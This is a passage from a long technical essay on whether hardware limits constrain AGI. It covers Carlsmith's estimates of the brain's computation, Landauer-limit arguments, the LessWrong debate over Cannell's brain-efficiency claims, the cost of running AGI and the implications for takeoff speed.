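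In an earlier, less pessimistic forecast discussed on the internet forum LessWrong, Dettmers considered about another 100-fold improvement realistic. That is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 207 times the H100's efficiency. How much of that improvement has already happened depends on what counts as an operation. From the A100 to Rubin, speed per chip rose 13-fold at 16 bits. If Rubin's 4-bit operations count as equal to the A100's 16-bit ones, it rose 112-fold, which would be all the improvement Dettmers considered realistic.

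In comments on the forum, tim_dettmers doubted that silicon could become as dense as the brain. He wrote that such dense silicon would overheat and that factories lost so many chips when making three-dimensional memory that it was barely worth producing. Stacked memory has since become standard in AI chips and has provided most of their growth in bandwidth, but heat is still a problem.

### Better models on the same hardware

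Slower progress in chips need not mean equally slow progress in AI. In December 2025 Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini models might signal a plateau, and he called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has shown no plateau since. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the OpenAI model of that name a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That rise, about 16 points a year, is slightly faster than the trend since 2024. The index does not separate the effects of hardware from those of better training, and it does not cover the physical work in Dettmers's definition of AGI. His deadline for scaling does not pass until the end of 2027.

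Some of the best evidence that AI can improve without better chips comes from Dettmers's own research. In 2024 he worked with an open model of 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test in which models fix reported bugs in real software. The model often miscopied function names. When he added a search that matched a misspelt name to the nearest real one, the model solved 7 per cent of the problems. Repairing incomplete commands raised this to 14 per cent, and further changes raised it to 24 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time.

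His group later trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model, starting with 32 GPUs. A larger model produced the training examples, and generating 7,000 of them for a particular codebase took 19 GPU-days. On that code, the smaller model matched the larger one, and with more examples it did better. Neither result shows that software can keep improving indefinitely, and the second depended on a larger model that somebody had already paid to train. But both weaken the inference in his essay that if GPUs stop improving, AI will too.

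## Using the brain's power supply to bound its computation

Neither Dettmers nor Fu estimates how much computation AGI would need. Writers who make such estimates usually start from the human brain, because it is the only known system that can do everything people can, and scientists have rough figures for its cells, connections and energy use. A computer that matched the brain's computing power would have enough for AGI, given the right software.

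In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain on every cognitive task. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He assumes that the computer also has enough memory and bandwidth, and that the necessary software exists. His central estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, about what one H100 does at 16-bit precision.

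### Counting parts, scaling up and comparing bandwidth

Carlsmith uses four methods. The mechanistic method estimates how much arithmetic it would take to imitate the brain's parts. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to one another across junctions called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each of the 10^11 neurons fires takes a similar amount, from 10^13 FLOP/s with the simple units used in AI to 10^17 FLOP/s with standard equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane.

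The true figure could be higher. A neural network trained in 2020 to copy a detailed model of one neuron needed 10^7 FLOPs per millisecond, which scales to 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. But Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower figure more convincing, and he illustrates one of them with an Nvidia V100. The chip has 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do.

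The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up. Between 1988 and 2008 the roboticist Hans Moravec published several estimates based on the retina. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and Moravec treated each as reporting edges and movement in one patch of the visual field. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and the eye needs about ten such results a second. The retina therefore does

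10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations a second.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000, which gives 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

Both steps of Moravec's estimate are open to doubt. His count leaves out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of by mass lowers the result to between 10^12 and 10^13, while using recent neural networks that predict the spikes of real retinal cells raises it to between 10^16 and 10^20. Carlsmith makes a similar estimate from image-recognition software and the visual cortex, but he doubts that it has a clear meaning to say what fraction of the cortex's work the software does.

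Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* discusses the communication method, which compares how fast brains and computers move data. By rough figures that Carlsmith did not check, neurons send 10^11 bytes a second to their neighbours and 10^9 across the brain. A V100 reads 10^12 bytes a second from memory and exchanges 3 × 10^11 with other chips. If the brain is no better than the chip at computing either, 10^14 FLOP/s would be enough to match it. A comparison of memory favours the brain, because storing one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

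### From 20 watts to bit erasures

The limit method starts from the brain's power and temperature alone. By Landauer's principle, a brain at 310 kelvin must release at least

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10^-21 joules

for each bit it erases. Most estimates of the brain's power lie between 10 and 20 watts, and Carlsmith takes 20 because he wants an upper bound. Dividing 20 joules a second by 2.97 × 10^-21 joules gives 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second, which he rounds to 7 × 10^21.

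Better data on the brain's energy use would not change the bound much. By loose estimates, 40 per cent of the energy goes on housekeeping such as making proteins and fats, and leaving that out lowers the bound only to 4 × 10^21. Cold air outside the head makes no difference either. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, explains that the brain has to get rid of entropy through the skull and the blood, so it is their temperature that matters. Parts of the brain that do no computing could absorb some entropy, but only a finite amount, so they could not keep doing so for the decades that a brain runs.

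### From erasures to FLOP/s

If the brain were a conventional digital computer, converting bit erasures to FLOP would be simple. A FLOP turns two n-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least n bits, and real circuits erase many more. The table shows how many 8-bit operations such a computer could do with 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

| What each operation erases | Bits erased | Operations per second |
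|---|---|---|
| One of the two 8-bit inputs | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| All the bits lost in an efficient digital multiplier | 512 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| One bit in each of a multiplier's 3,000 transistors | 3,000 | 2.3 × 10^18 |

The brain may compute quite differently from a digital computer. An analogue circuit can multiply with 4 to 8 transistors, where a digital one needs 3,000. The number of erasures also doesn't measure how hard a problem is. Factoring a number into two primes need not erase anything, since each product has only one pair of prime factors, but it can take an enormous number of FLOPs.

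Carlsmith compares the problem to using the mortar in an old bridge to estimate how many bricks a new one will need. Suppose each brick takes a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds. Then 100,000 bricks are enough if the old bridge is brick, but they might not be if it is steel.

To get from 7 × 10^21 erasures to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, he therefore needs two further premises that Landauer's principle doesn't support. The first is that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average. The second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation.

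Riedel defends the first premise with the example of a rock flying towards someone's head. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to discard almost all the information they carry to choose between dodging left and dodging right. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that brains could have used reversible operations from the start if any had evolved.

Another argument avoids the question of erasure by asking how much heat the brain's operations release. A single spike releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT. One molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases about 25 kT, and Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the work of a FLOP. On 20 watts the brain can use about 2 × 10^20 molecules a second, so by his estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match it. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument stronger, but it no longer depends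 on Landauer's limit. Michael Frank, who designs reversible chips, saw no sign in biology of the kind of computing his field is trying to achieve, although he thought some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain's computing.

### What the physicists thought of the bound

Riedel told Open Philanthropy that he was very convinced of the cap on bit erasures, and that the same number of FLOP/s would very probably be enough to simulate the brain's computing. The second claim assumes that a digital computer can do this with modest overhead, and he would be fairly shocked if it couldn't. He expects the brain to compute far less than the bound allows, because most of what happens in its cells produces entropy without computing anything.

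David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute considers the calculation legitimate as a first pass, but says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* that a rigorous version would take a large research project. Landauer's formula applies to a drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, whereas the brain constantly takes in new inputs and performs many computations at once while its total entropy hardly changes. Wolpert also expects the method to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its spikes. On the second premise, he cautions that the brain's chemistry may directly perform some operations that take a lot of computation to simulate in silicon.

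Wolpert and Riedel disagree about reversible computing. Wolpert thinks it saves nothing in a machine that people use repeatedly, because they must eventually erase everything it has stored. If so, the brain could not escape the bound by computing reversibly. Riedel relies on Bennett's method of running the program backwards, which leaves only the inputs and answers to erase. In most interesting computations, the inputs and answers are much smaller than the intermediate results.

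In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, compares using the brain's power supply to bound its computation to using the world's population to bound the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He is almost certain that the brain's actual computation is many orders of magnitude below the bound. To get near it, neurons would have to do a great deal of hidden computing internally, yet they differ little between species, including simple ones with very few neurons.

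Kaplan still finds the bound useful for answering people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or who think that matching it would take a detailed biophysical simulation. The most detailed neuron model in Carlsmith's comparison would need about 10^24 FLOP/s for a whole brain, roughly 140 times the bound. If the two premises hold, most of those operations would simulate chemistry that the brain doesn't use to compute.

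Carlsmith's probabilities draw on all the methods. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent. He considers a requirement above 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s very unlikely. He also warns that the experts were not a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured people who expect low requirements.

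### What the brain does and what the task needs

The limit method bounds the number of operations the brain performs. Given the two premises, that much computation would be enough for the brain's tasks, but the method does not give the minimum needed. A person multiplying two 32-bit numbers mentally uses a vast number of spikes, while a chip needs one operation. The brain is also made of slow, unreliable cells, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch. A program without those constraints may need far less computation.

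Language models show how large the difference can be for some tasks. DeepSeek-V3 does about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOPs per token, so writing 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone types, takes 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is about 1/270 of Carlsmith's central estimate. The model cannot do everything people can, so AGI may need much more.

None of Carlsmith's methods provides a minimum requirement for computation, so brain estimates cannot support the argument that hardware will remain too weak for AGI. They can support the argument that hardware will become powerful enough, which needs an estimate of how much computation is sufficient.

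Another objection is that FLOPs and operations at synapses are different kinds of operation. A FLOP combines two numbers of fixed precision. A spike arriving at a synapse changes the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on recent activity, and may also change the synapse. The number of FLOPs needed to simulate the synapses depends on the model. Updating every synapse once a millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

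Saying that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s is therefore misleading. The objection is less serious for Carlsmith's question, which is how many FLOPs would be enough to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. That question has an answer as long as a digital computer can do the brain's tasks at all, but the answer is very uncertain because the units are hard to convert.

### Learning per joule

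Takahashi and Hayashi apply Landauer's limit to learning. They measure how many new bits about the structure of its environment a system stores per joule. If the system reuses its memory and spends energy resetting it, it can store at most as many new bits as it could erase with the same energy. They describe this maximum as a benchmark far beyond current hardware, and they warn that two systems are comparable only if they perform the same task and their energy use is counted in the same way.

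Reilly and Lloyd's comparison of brains with AI does not meet this condition. A fairer comparison would count the energy a brain uses while a person is learning. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours over 30 years. If the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 drew 700 watts each, they used 1.9 million kilowatt-hours in the main stage of training, about 350 times as much. Even this comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain.

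### Brain estimates and the hardware of 2026

The next table compares peak 16-bit speeds with Carlsmith's central estimate and with the level he thinks has less than a 10 per cent chance of being too low for the task.

| Hardware | FLOP/s | Multiple of 10^15 | Multiple of 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| One Rubin chip | 4 × 10^15 | 4 | 0.000004 |
| 100,000 B200s | 2.3 × 10^20 | 230,000 | 0.23 |
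| One-gigawatt Rubin site | 1.6 × 10^21 | 1.6 million | 1.6 |

At 20 per cent utilisation, the B200 cluster would still exceed the central estimate by a factor of about 45,000. For a single chip, memory is a tighter constraint than computation. Storing one byte per synapse would take 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, which would fill 1,250 to 12,500 H100s. Fetching one byte per spike would require the bandwidth of 3 to 300 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has more than enough memory and bandwidth.

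If the central estimate is even roughly right, computers are already powerful enough to run AGI, and the obstacle to building it must be the software, including the training that produces it. In 2020, a V100 could do 10^14 FLOP/s and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10^17, enough to cover the estimates that Carlsmith found most plausible. Carlsmith cautions that his estimates do not imply that AI will match the brain soon.

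AGI would be physically possible even if it required 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At 16-bit precision, that would take about 4.4 gigawatts with Rubin hardware, or about 60 megawatts with chips at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency limit. Running one such system today would be possible but extremely expensive.

Training a system takes far more computation than running it once, because the system has to run many times to learn. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took a billion times as many FLOPs to train as it uses to classify one image. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could train systems of various kinds, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes estimating the brain's computation as the first step of her forecast.

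Suppose a computer could learn what a person learns in 30 years, using only as much computation as the person's brain does in that time. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, this would take about 10^24 FLOPs, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. If it performs 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, this would take 6.6 × 10^30 FLOPs, close to the 10^31 at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that delays make a three-month training run impossible. Nobody knows how to make a computer learn that efficiently, and a method that needed a thousand times as much experience would raise both totals a thousandfold.

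## Whether the brain is already near the physical limit

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and uses enough power to erase about seven million bits per operation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reportedly said in late 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limits of thermodynamics. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on LessWrong, argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size.

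Cannell thinks the brain's distance from the physical limit affects the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could improve another millionfold after matching it, which is about 20 doublings. Cannell expected these to take perhaps two decades, or far less if AI sped up the work. At the two-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for AI chips, they would take 40 years. If the brain is already near the limit, hardware that matches it can improve little further, so AGI would arrive near the end of hardware progress and takeoff would be slower.

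The figure of six orders of magnitude comes from counting each operation as one bit erasure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) does this when it compares the brain's 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule with the Landauer limit of 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule, which is 70,000 to 7 million times higher. Cannell argues that an operation in the brain needs far more energy than one erasure, because it has to be reliable, precise and connected to other parts of the brain.

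### Reliable bits and rows of tiles

Like Zhirnov and colleagues, Cannell calculates the probability that heat flips a bit as e^(−E_b/kT), where E_b is the energy that holds the bit in place. He treats 0.1 electronvolts as enough for low reliability and 1 electronvolt as enough for high reliability. At 300 kelvin, the formula gives error probabilities of 2 per cent and 1.6 × 10^-17. Cannell gives the second probability as 10^-25 and concludes that a graphics processor built from such bits would make about two errors a month. The formula implies around a hundred errors a second, and an error rate of two a month would require about 1.5 electronvolts per bit. The correction raises his minimum energy by half, which matters little in an estimate of orders of magnitude.

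He then applies this energy to wires. Zhirnov and Cavin's model of the smallest possible switch divides a chip into tiles about as wide as an electron's wavelength, which is 1.2 nanometres at 1 electronvolt. Cannell treats a wire as a row of these tiles, each of which loses E_b when it passes the bit to the next. At 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules) per tile, the loss is about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. At 0.1 electronvolts per tile, he gets 10 femtojoules. (An electron with that energy has a wavelength of 3.9 nanometres, and tiles of that size would lower the figure to 4.) Wires in real chips fall within his range of 10 to 100 femtojoules, and one low-voltage design he cites uses 40.4.

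The brain has about 10^9 metres of wiring, or 10^18 nanometres. If every part of it carries 10 bits a second, it needs at least

10 × 10^18 × 10^-19 = 1 watt.

Cannell concludes that the brain's signalling energy is within about an order of magnitude of this minimum. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) cites analyses that support his focus on wiring. They found that most of the brain's energy goes to communication between neurons, not to computation.

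The data rate of 10 bits a second is doubtful. Elsewhere Cannell assumes that a synapse receives a spike about once every two seconds, so each spike would have to carry about 20 bits. The timing of a spike can convey several bits, but if each spike carried only one, the wires would need 0.05 watts.

### Synapses as multipliers

A synapse changes the strength of a signal, and Cannell treats this as multiplying the signal by a stored number. It does so with many charged particles, each of which may or may not cross the cell membrane. The randomness averages out when there are more of them. For N particles that each go the wrong way with probability p, he gives the precision in bits as

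β ≈ log2 N − ½ log2(2πeNp(1 − p)).

At the brain's voltage of about 70 millivolts, p is roughly 0.06. This makes 2πep(1 − p) close to 1, so the formula reduces to N = 2^(2β). A precision of 8 bits therefore takes 65,536 particles, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts each, they use about 10^-15 joules. Cannell estimates that the brain's 2 × 10^14 synapses perform 10^14 to 10^15 such multiplications a second, which takes 0.1 to 1 watt. He notes that a typical transmission does move about 100,000 ions across the membrane.

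Every extra bit of precision quadruples the energy, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits. Cannell chose it partly because artificial neural networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well. But the measurements he cites from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, average about 5 bits, which would take only 1,024 particles. He expects the most precise synapses to use most of the energy, which would bring the average energy use closer to his figure.

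The table compares his inputs with the lower values, without changing his physics.

| Minimum power | Cannell's inputs | One bit per spike and 5-bit synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Wires | 1 W | 0.05 W |
| Synapses | 0.1 to 1 W | 0.002 to 0.016 W |
| Total | 1.1 to 2 W | 0.05 to 0.07 W |
| Cannell's 10 W for the brain, divided by the total | 5 to 9 | 150 to 190 |

Even if Cannell is right about tiles and multipliers, then, the brain could be two orders of magnitude from his limit instead of one.

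One objection to Cannell's multipliers is that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue, as the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil pointed out in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has 16 bits of input, and erasing them takes about 0.3 electronvolts, a 20,000th of Cannell's figure. Cannell replied that this ignores how multipliers work, and that a minimal digital one needs about 10,000 devices and 100,000 segments of wire. Carlsmith's figure of 512 erased bits works out to about 9 electronvolts, a 700th of Cannell's.

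Another commenter found it implausible that a synapse could be near a thermodynamic limit, because it releases thousands of molecules and lets in thousands of ions to transmit one spike, and the cell must then spend energy pumping them back. Cannell answered that the synapse needs all these particles for precision, and that it also stores the connection's strength and adjusts it during learning. This answer works only if thought requires that much precision at each synapse. Cannell's calculation may give the energy needed to imitate a synapse rather than the energy needed for its contribution to thinking.

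*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) makes an even stronger claim than Cannell's. It estimates that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. This ratio depends heavily on the assumed number of operations. The calculation assumes 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second that each erase 128 bits, which takes at least 2.37 watts at body temperature. With Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second, the same formula gives a minimum of 0.38 milliwatts, and the brain's 3 watts is about 7,900 times the limit.

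### Heat and the size of the brain

Shorter wires would save energy, and Cannell accepts that a computer equal to the brain could otherwise be 10 to 100 times smaller in radius, but he argues that heat prevents this. He assumes the brain gives off 10 watts from a surface of 0.01 square metres. Using the Stefan–Boltzmann law, he calculates that it would reach 375 kelvin, hot enough to boil blood, if it could lose heat only by radiation. At the same power, it would reach about 1,180 kelvin with a tenth of the radius and about 3,750 kelvin with a hundredth.

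The surface area is too small. A sphere with the volume Cannell gives the brain, 1,000 cubic centimetres, has a surface of 0.048 square metres and would settle at about 246 kelvin (−27 °C) in empty space.

The larger problem is that blood cools a brain, and air or water cools a chip, much faster than radiation does. Cannell replied that he gave the temperatures only to show why active cooling is necessary. But active cooling could easily handle the heat from a brain with a tenth of the radius. By Cannell's figures, such a brain would give off about 10 watts per square centimetre, and experimenters have removed 790 watts per square centimetre from silicon. His model also implies that the smaller brain would use less power, because its wires would be shorter.

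Cannell uses the same reasoning to explain why the brain is slow. If a machine like the brain uses 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second, it would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. An animal could not get that much power from food, but a data centre can supply it. The brain uses its energy on a memory that is much larger than a graphics processor's but read more slowly.

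### What happens in a wire

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, rejects the tile model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. He considers a wire 100 micrometres long, with the voltage at one end rising smoothly over 100 picoseconds. A signal travelling at half the speed of light crosses the wire in less than one picosecond, so the whole wire is at practically the same voltage at any moment.

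Copying a bit from one tile to the next takes a minimum amount of energy because it reduces the number of possible states. Two independent bits can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, but after copying they can only be 00 or 11. The parts of Byrnes's wire never had different values, so no states disappear and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy per nanometre.

Wires do lose energy, but Byrnes explains the loss by capacitance. Charging a wire takes energy CV², and on average only every other bit differs from the one before it. With a capacitance of 8.9 × 10^-11 farads per metre and 0.5 volts, the loss is

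½ × 8.9 × 10^-11 × 0.5² = 1.1 × 10^-11 joules per metre,

or 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell had taken his model's agreement with real chips as strong evidence for it. One electron per volt per tile comes to 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre, close to the capacitance of a real wire, and he could not believe that this was a coincidence. Byrnes thinks it is one. Since the ordinary formula predicts the same losses, the agreement cannot show that wires consist of tiles.

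The two models differ on what would happen at lower voltages. Byrnes calculates that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the thermal noise in a wire. Chips use about 500 millivolts because their transistors need that much to switch. By the same formula, wires at 0.7 millivolts would lose about 500,000 times less energy. To run its wires at that voltage, a chip would need either a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or a different kind of switch, such as a mechanical relay that carries many charges at once. Researchers have demonstrated some of these devices in the laboratory. Byrnes credits the idea to Eli Yablonovitch of the University of California, Berkeley, whose research centre received $50 million over ten years from the US National Science Foundation. Byrnes sees no law of physics that would prevent such devices, but doesn't expect them in commercial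 chips soon.

A commenter who checked Zhirnov and Cavin's papers found that they don't support Cannell's use of tiles. Zhirnov and Cavin assign an energy to each tile only in the densest possible chip, where every switch has to pass its bit to about four others. That energy is needed to copy the bit reliably, not to move it a certain distance. For long wires, they use the same capacitance formula as Byrnes.

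### A cable that beats the bound

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the CMOS estimate, suggested testing Cannell's model by looking for an ordinary cable that loses less energy than the model allows. Erdil doubted that one existed. A commenter called spxtr then calculated the losses in 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable, which has one conductor inside another.

At 5 gigahertz, this cable weakens a signal by 10.9 decibels per 100 metres. If 1 watt goes in, the power that comes out is

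10^(−10.9/10) = 0.081 watts,

and the other 0.919 watts turn into heat. (spxtr used 0.094 and 0.906, which hardly changes the result.) The thermal noise at 370 kelvin, the highest temperature for which the cable is rated, is

kTB = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 370 × 5 × 10^9 = 2.6 × 10^-11 watts,

where B is the bandwidth of 5 gigahertz. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most data that a channel can carry without errors:

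B log2(1 + S/N) = 5 × 10^9 × log2(3.2 × 10^9) = 1.6 × 10^11 bits a second,

where S is the signal power received and N the noise. Dividing the heat by the data rate and by the cable's length of 10^5 millimetres gives

0.919 / (1.6 × 10^11 × 10^5) = 5.8 × 10^-17 joules,

or just under 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. spxtr gives it as about 0.05. This is over 150 times below the bottom of Cannell's range. A hundred times more noise would raise it only to 0.07, and a weaker signal would lower it further.

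Cannell replied that his figure was for wires a few nanometres wide, much thinner than a coaxial cable, that lose the energy of every bit. He had never meant it as a limit on all communication, he said. He added that real cable equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far more than spxtr calculated. spxtr pointed out that those figures include the powered electronics at each end. Even with the electronics, they are below Cannell's figure of 10.

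He also conceded that calling the limit fundamental had been a mistake. He now defends a trade-off in which a wire can use less energy if it is thicker or slower. As evidence, he points out that evolution and engineers arrived at similar energies using different materials. But his own example weakens the estimate for the brain. Following Ralph Merkle, he puts the loss in axons with an insulating sheath at about 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, a twentieth of the rate behind his 1-watt minimum, which would be impossible if that rate were a true minimum.

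### Erasing a bit without losing its barrier

The other disputed premise is that erasing a reliable bit must dissipate about 1 electronvolt, or 39 kT. DaemonicSigil argued that a bit needs a high energy barrier only while it is stored, so the computer can lower the barrier before erasing the bit and recover most of the energy.

In *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil simulated this with a particle that hops at random among four states in a row. The outer states stand for 0 and 1, and the two between them start at high energy to form the barrier. The procedure gradually lowers the middle states and raises the outer ones, so the particle moves to the middle whichever side it started on. It then pushes the particle slowly to one side. The table compares this procedure with simpler methods at an error probability of 10^-15. The unit of time, τ, is roughly how long the particle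 takes to hop between states of equal energy.

| Method | Energy lost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier, slow erasure | 0.79 kT | 139 τ |
| Barrier stays up, and the particle has to go over it | about 20 kT | not given |
| Barrier comes down first | 0.81 kT | about 1,200 τ |

Reliable erasure therefore used only slightly more energy than Landauer's limit of 0.69 kT, and about 1/48 as much as Cannell's electronvolt. If τ were a picosecond, the erasure would take just over a nanosecond.

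Cannell objected that the machinery that raises and lowers the states must itself work reliably, and that the simulation left out the energy this takes. DaemonicSigil replied that the machinery makes the same movements whatever the bit was, so it creates no new information to erase. Cannell also thought the simulation had averaged over many attempts instead of erasing one particular bit reliably. He was mistaken, because the success rate in the simulation approaches 100 per cent, and only the energy is an average.

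Michael Frank, whose work on reversible chips both sides had cited, joined the discussion. He explained that his statements about high energies concerned conventional designs, which discard each signal's energy. More complicated methods can get closer to kT ln 2 but take longer, and he warned that most studies of them ignore the energy that the controls use. Jun and colleagues' experiment fits this account, because they got close to Landauer's limit despite a high barrier but did not count the electricity that ran the apparatus.

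### The limit for conventional computers

When DaemonicSigil objected to the word "thermodynamic", Cannell replied that he meant the limits of conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit, and that he should have said so more consistently. The claim is much weaker in this form because it does not cover reversible logic, superconducting wires or the low-voltage switches that Byrnes describes.

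The weaker claim has some independent support. At Cannell's higher figure of 10^15 operations a second on 10 watts, the brain performs 10^14 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4 bits, or about 1.2 × 10^15 at 8 bits if the energy grows with the number of gates. The 8-bit figure is only 12 times the brain's efficiency, and the estimate is based on the properties of transistors and wires, with no assumption about tiles. But at Cannell's lower figure of 10^14 operations a second, the best chip would be 120 times as efficient as the brain. A brain close to the limit of ordinary chips could still be many orders of magnitude from the limit of physics, so Cannell and Yudkowsky could both be roughly right about different limits.

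The debate over wires and erasure took place largely in 2023, when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a $250 prize for checking Cannell's argument. The contest drew more than 100 detailed comments. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he announced awards of $150 each, which he, Cannell and Eli Tyre paid for. He named Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes as winners and recognized spxtr's comments alongside theirs. He judged the entries as a layman, on whether they made new technical arguments, not on what they said about takeoff. He had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but after the contest he thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about the design of brains and computers sensible.

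### What an inefficient AGI would cost

Byrnes doesn't think the argument about wires matters much for the danger from AI. He argues that even if a server used 1,000 times as much power as a brain to match a person's abilities, its electricity would cost less than the minimum wage.

At a thousand times the brain's 20 watts, the server would use 20 kilowatts. Its electricity would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $2.80 with cooling and electrical losses at the rate Epoch AI estimates. The US federal minimum wage, set in 2009, is $7.25 an hour. Without cooling and electrical losses, the server could use about 3,600 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost that much.

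The chips would cost more than the electricity. Twenty B200s draw about 20 kilowatts. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, they would cost $600,000 to $800,000, or $14 to $18 an hour over five years of continuous use. Such a server would cost less than many professionals but more than some workers, and halving the chips' electricity use would reduce the total cost by less than a tenth. Byrnes likewise expects the world to run short of chips long before it runs short of electricity.

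Cannell largely agreed, but said that efficiency matters for robots, which have to carry their power supply. He also calculated that 5 terawatts, which by his figure was more than the world then produced, would support only 250 million AGIs at 20 kilowatts each. That would limit their number, but 250 million additional workers who never slept would still transform the economy.

His own essay also gives reason to doubt that AGI needs hardware as efficient as the brain. He estimated that about 1,000 graphics processors of 2021 had enough memory for a network the size of the brain, and enough speed to run 1,000 copies of it at once. Each copy would use about a kilowatt, 100 times his figure for a brain, and its electricity would cost 10 cents an hour. In the comments, he said that people could already train such a system if they knew the right algorithms. If so, AGI could arrive while hardware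 still has room to become 100 times more energy-efficient, even if the brain is at the physical limit.

### What follows for takeoff

If Cannell is right about energy, a rapid takeoff could not come from a millionfold improvement in ordinary chips. His main target was a scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky, in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code and soon becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient. Critics replied that rewriting code changes how much the AI achieves with each operation, not the hardware's efficiency, so a limit on energy per operation does not restrict it. Cannell does argue that the brain's algorithms are nearly optimal too. He cites how few steps the brain needs to recognise an image, and how closely artificial networks have come to resemble the visual system. He admits that this part of his case is less firm, and he excludes the methods people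 learn, such as those they use to discover new physics. Some people are far better at science than others although their brains use about the same power, which suggests that software could still improve a lot.

Even if the brain is near the physical limit of efficiency, that would not limit how many machines an AI could use. A brain uses 20 watts, so a gigawatt could power 50 million of them. The brain also had to run on food, shed its heat through blood and fit inside a skull, and none of those constraints applies to a data centre.

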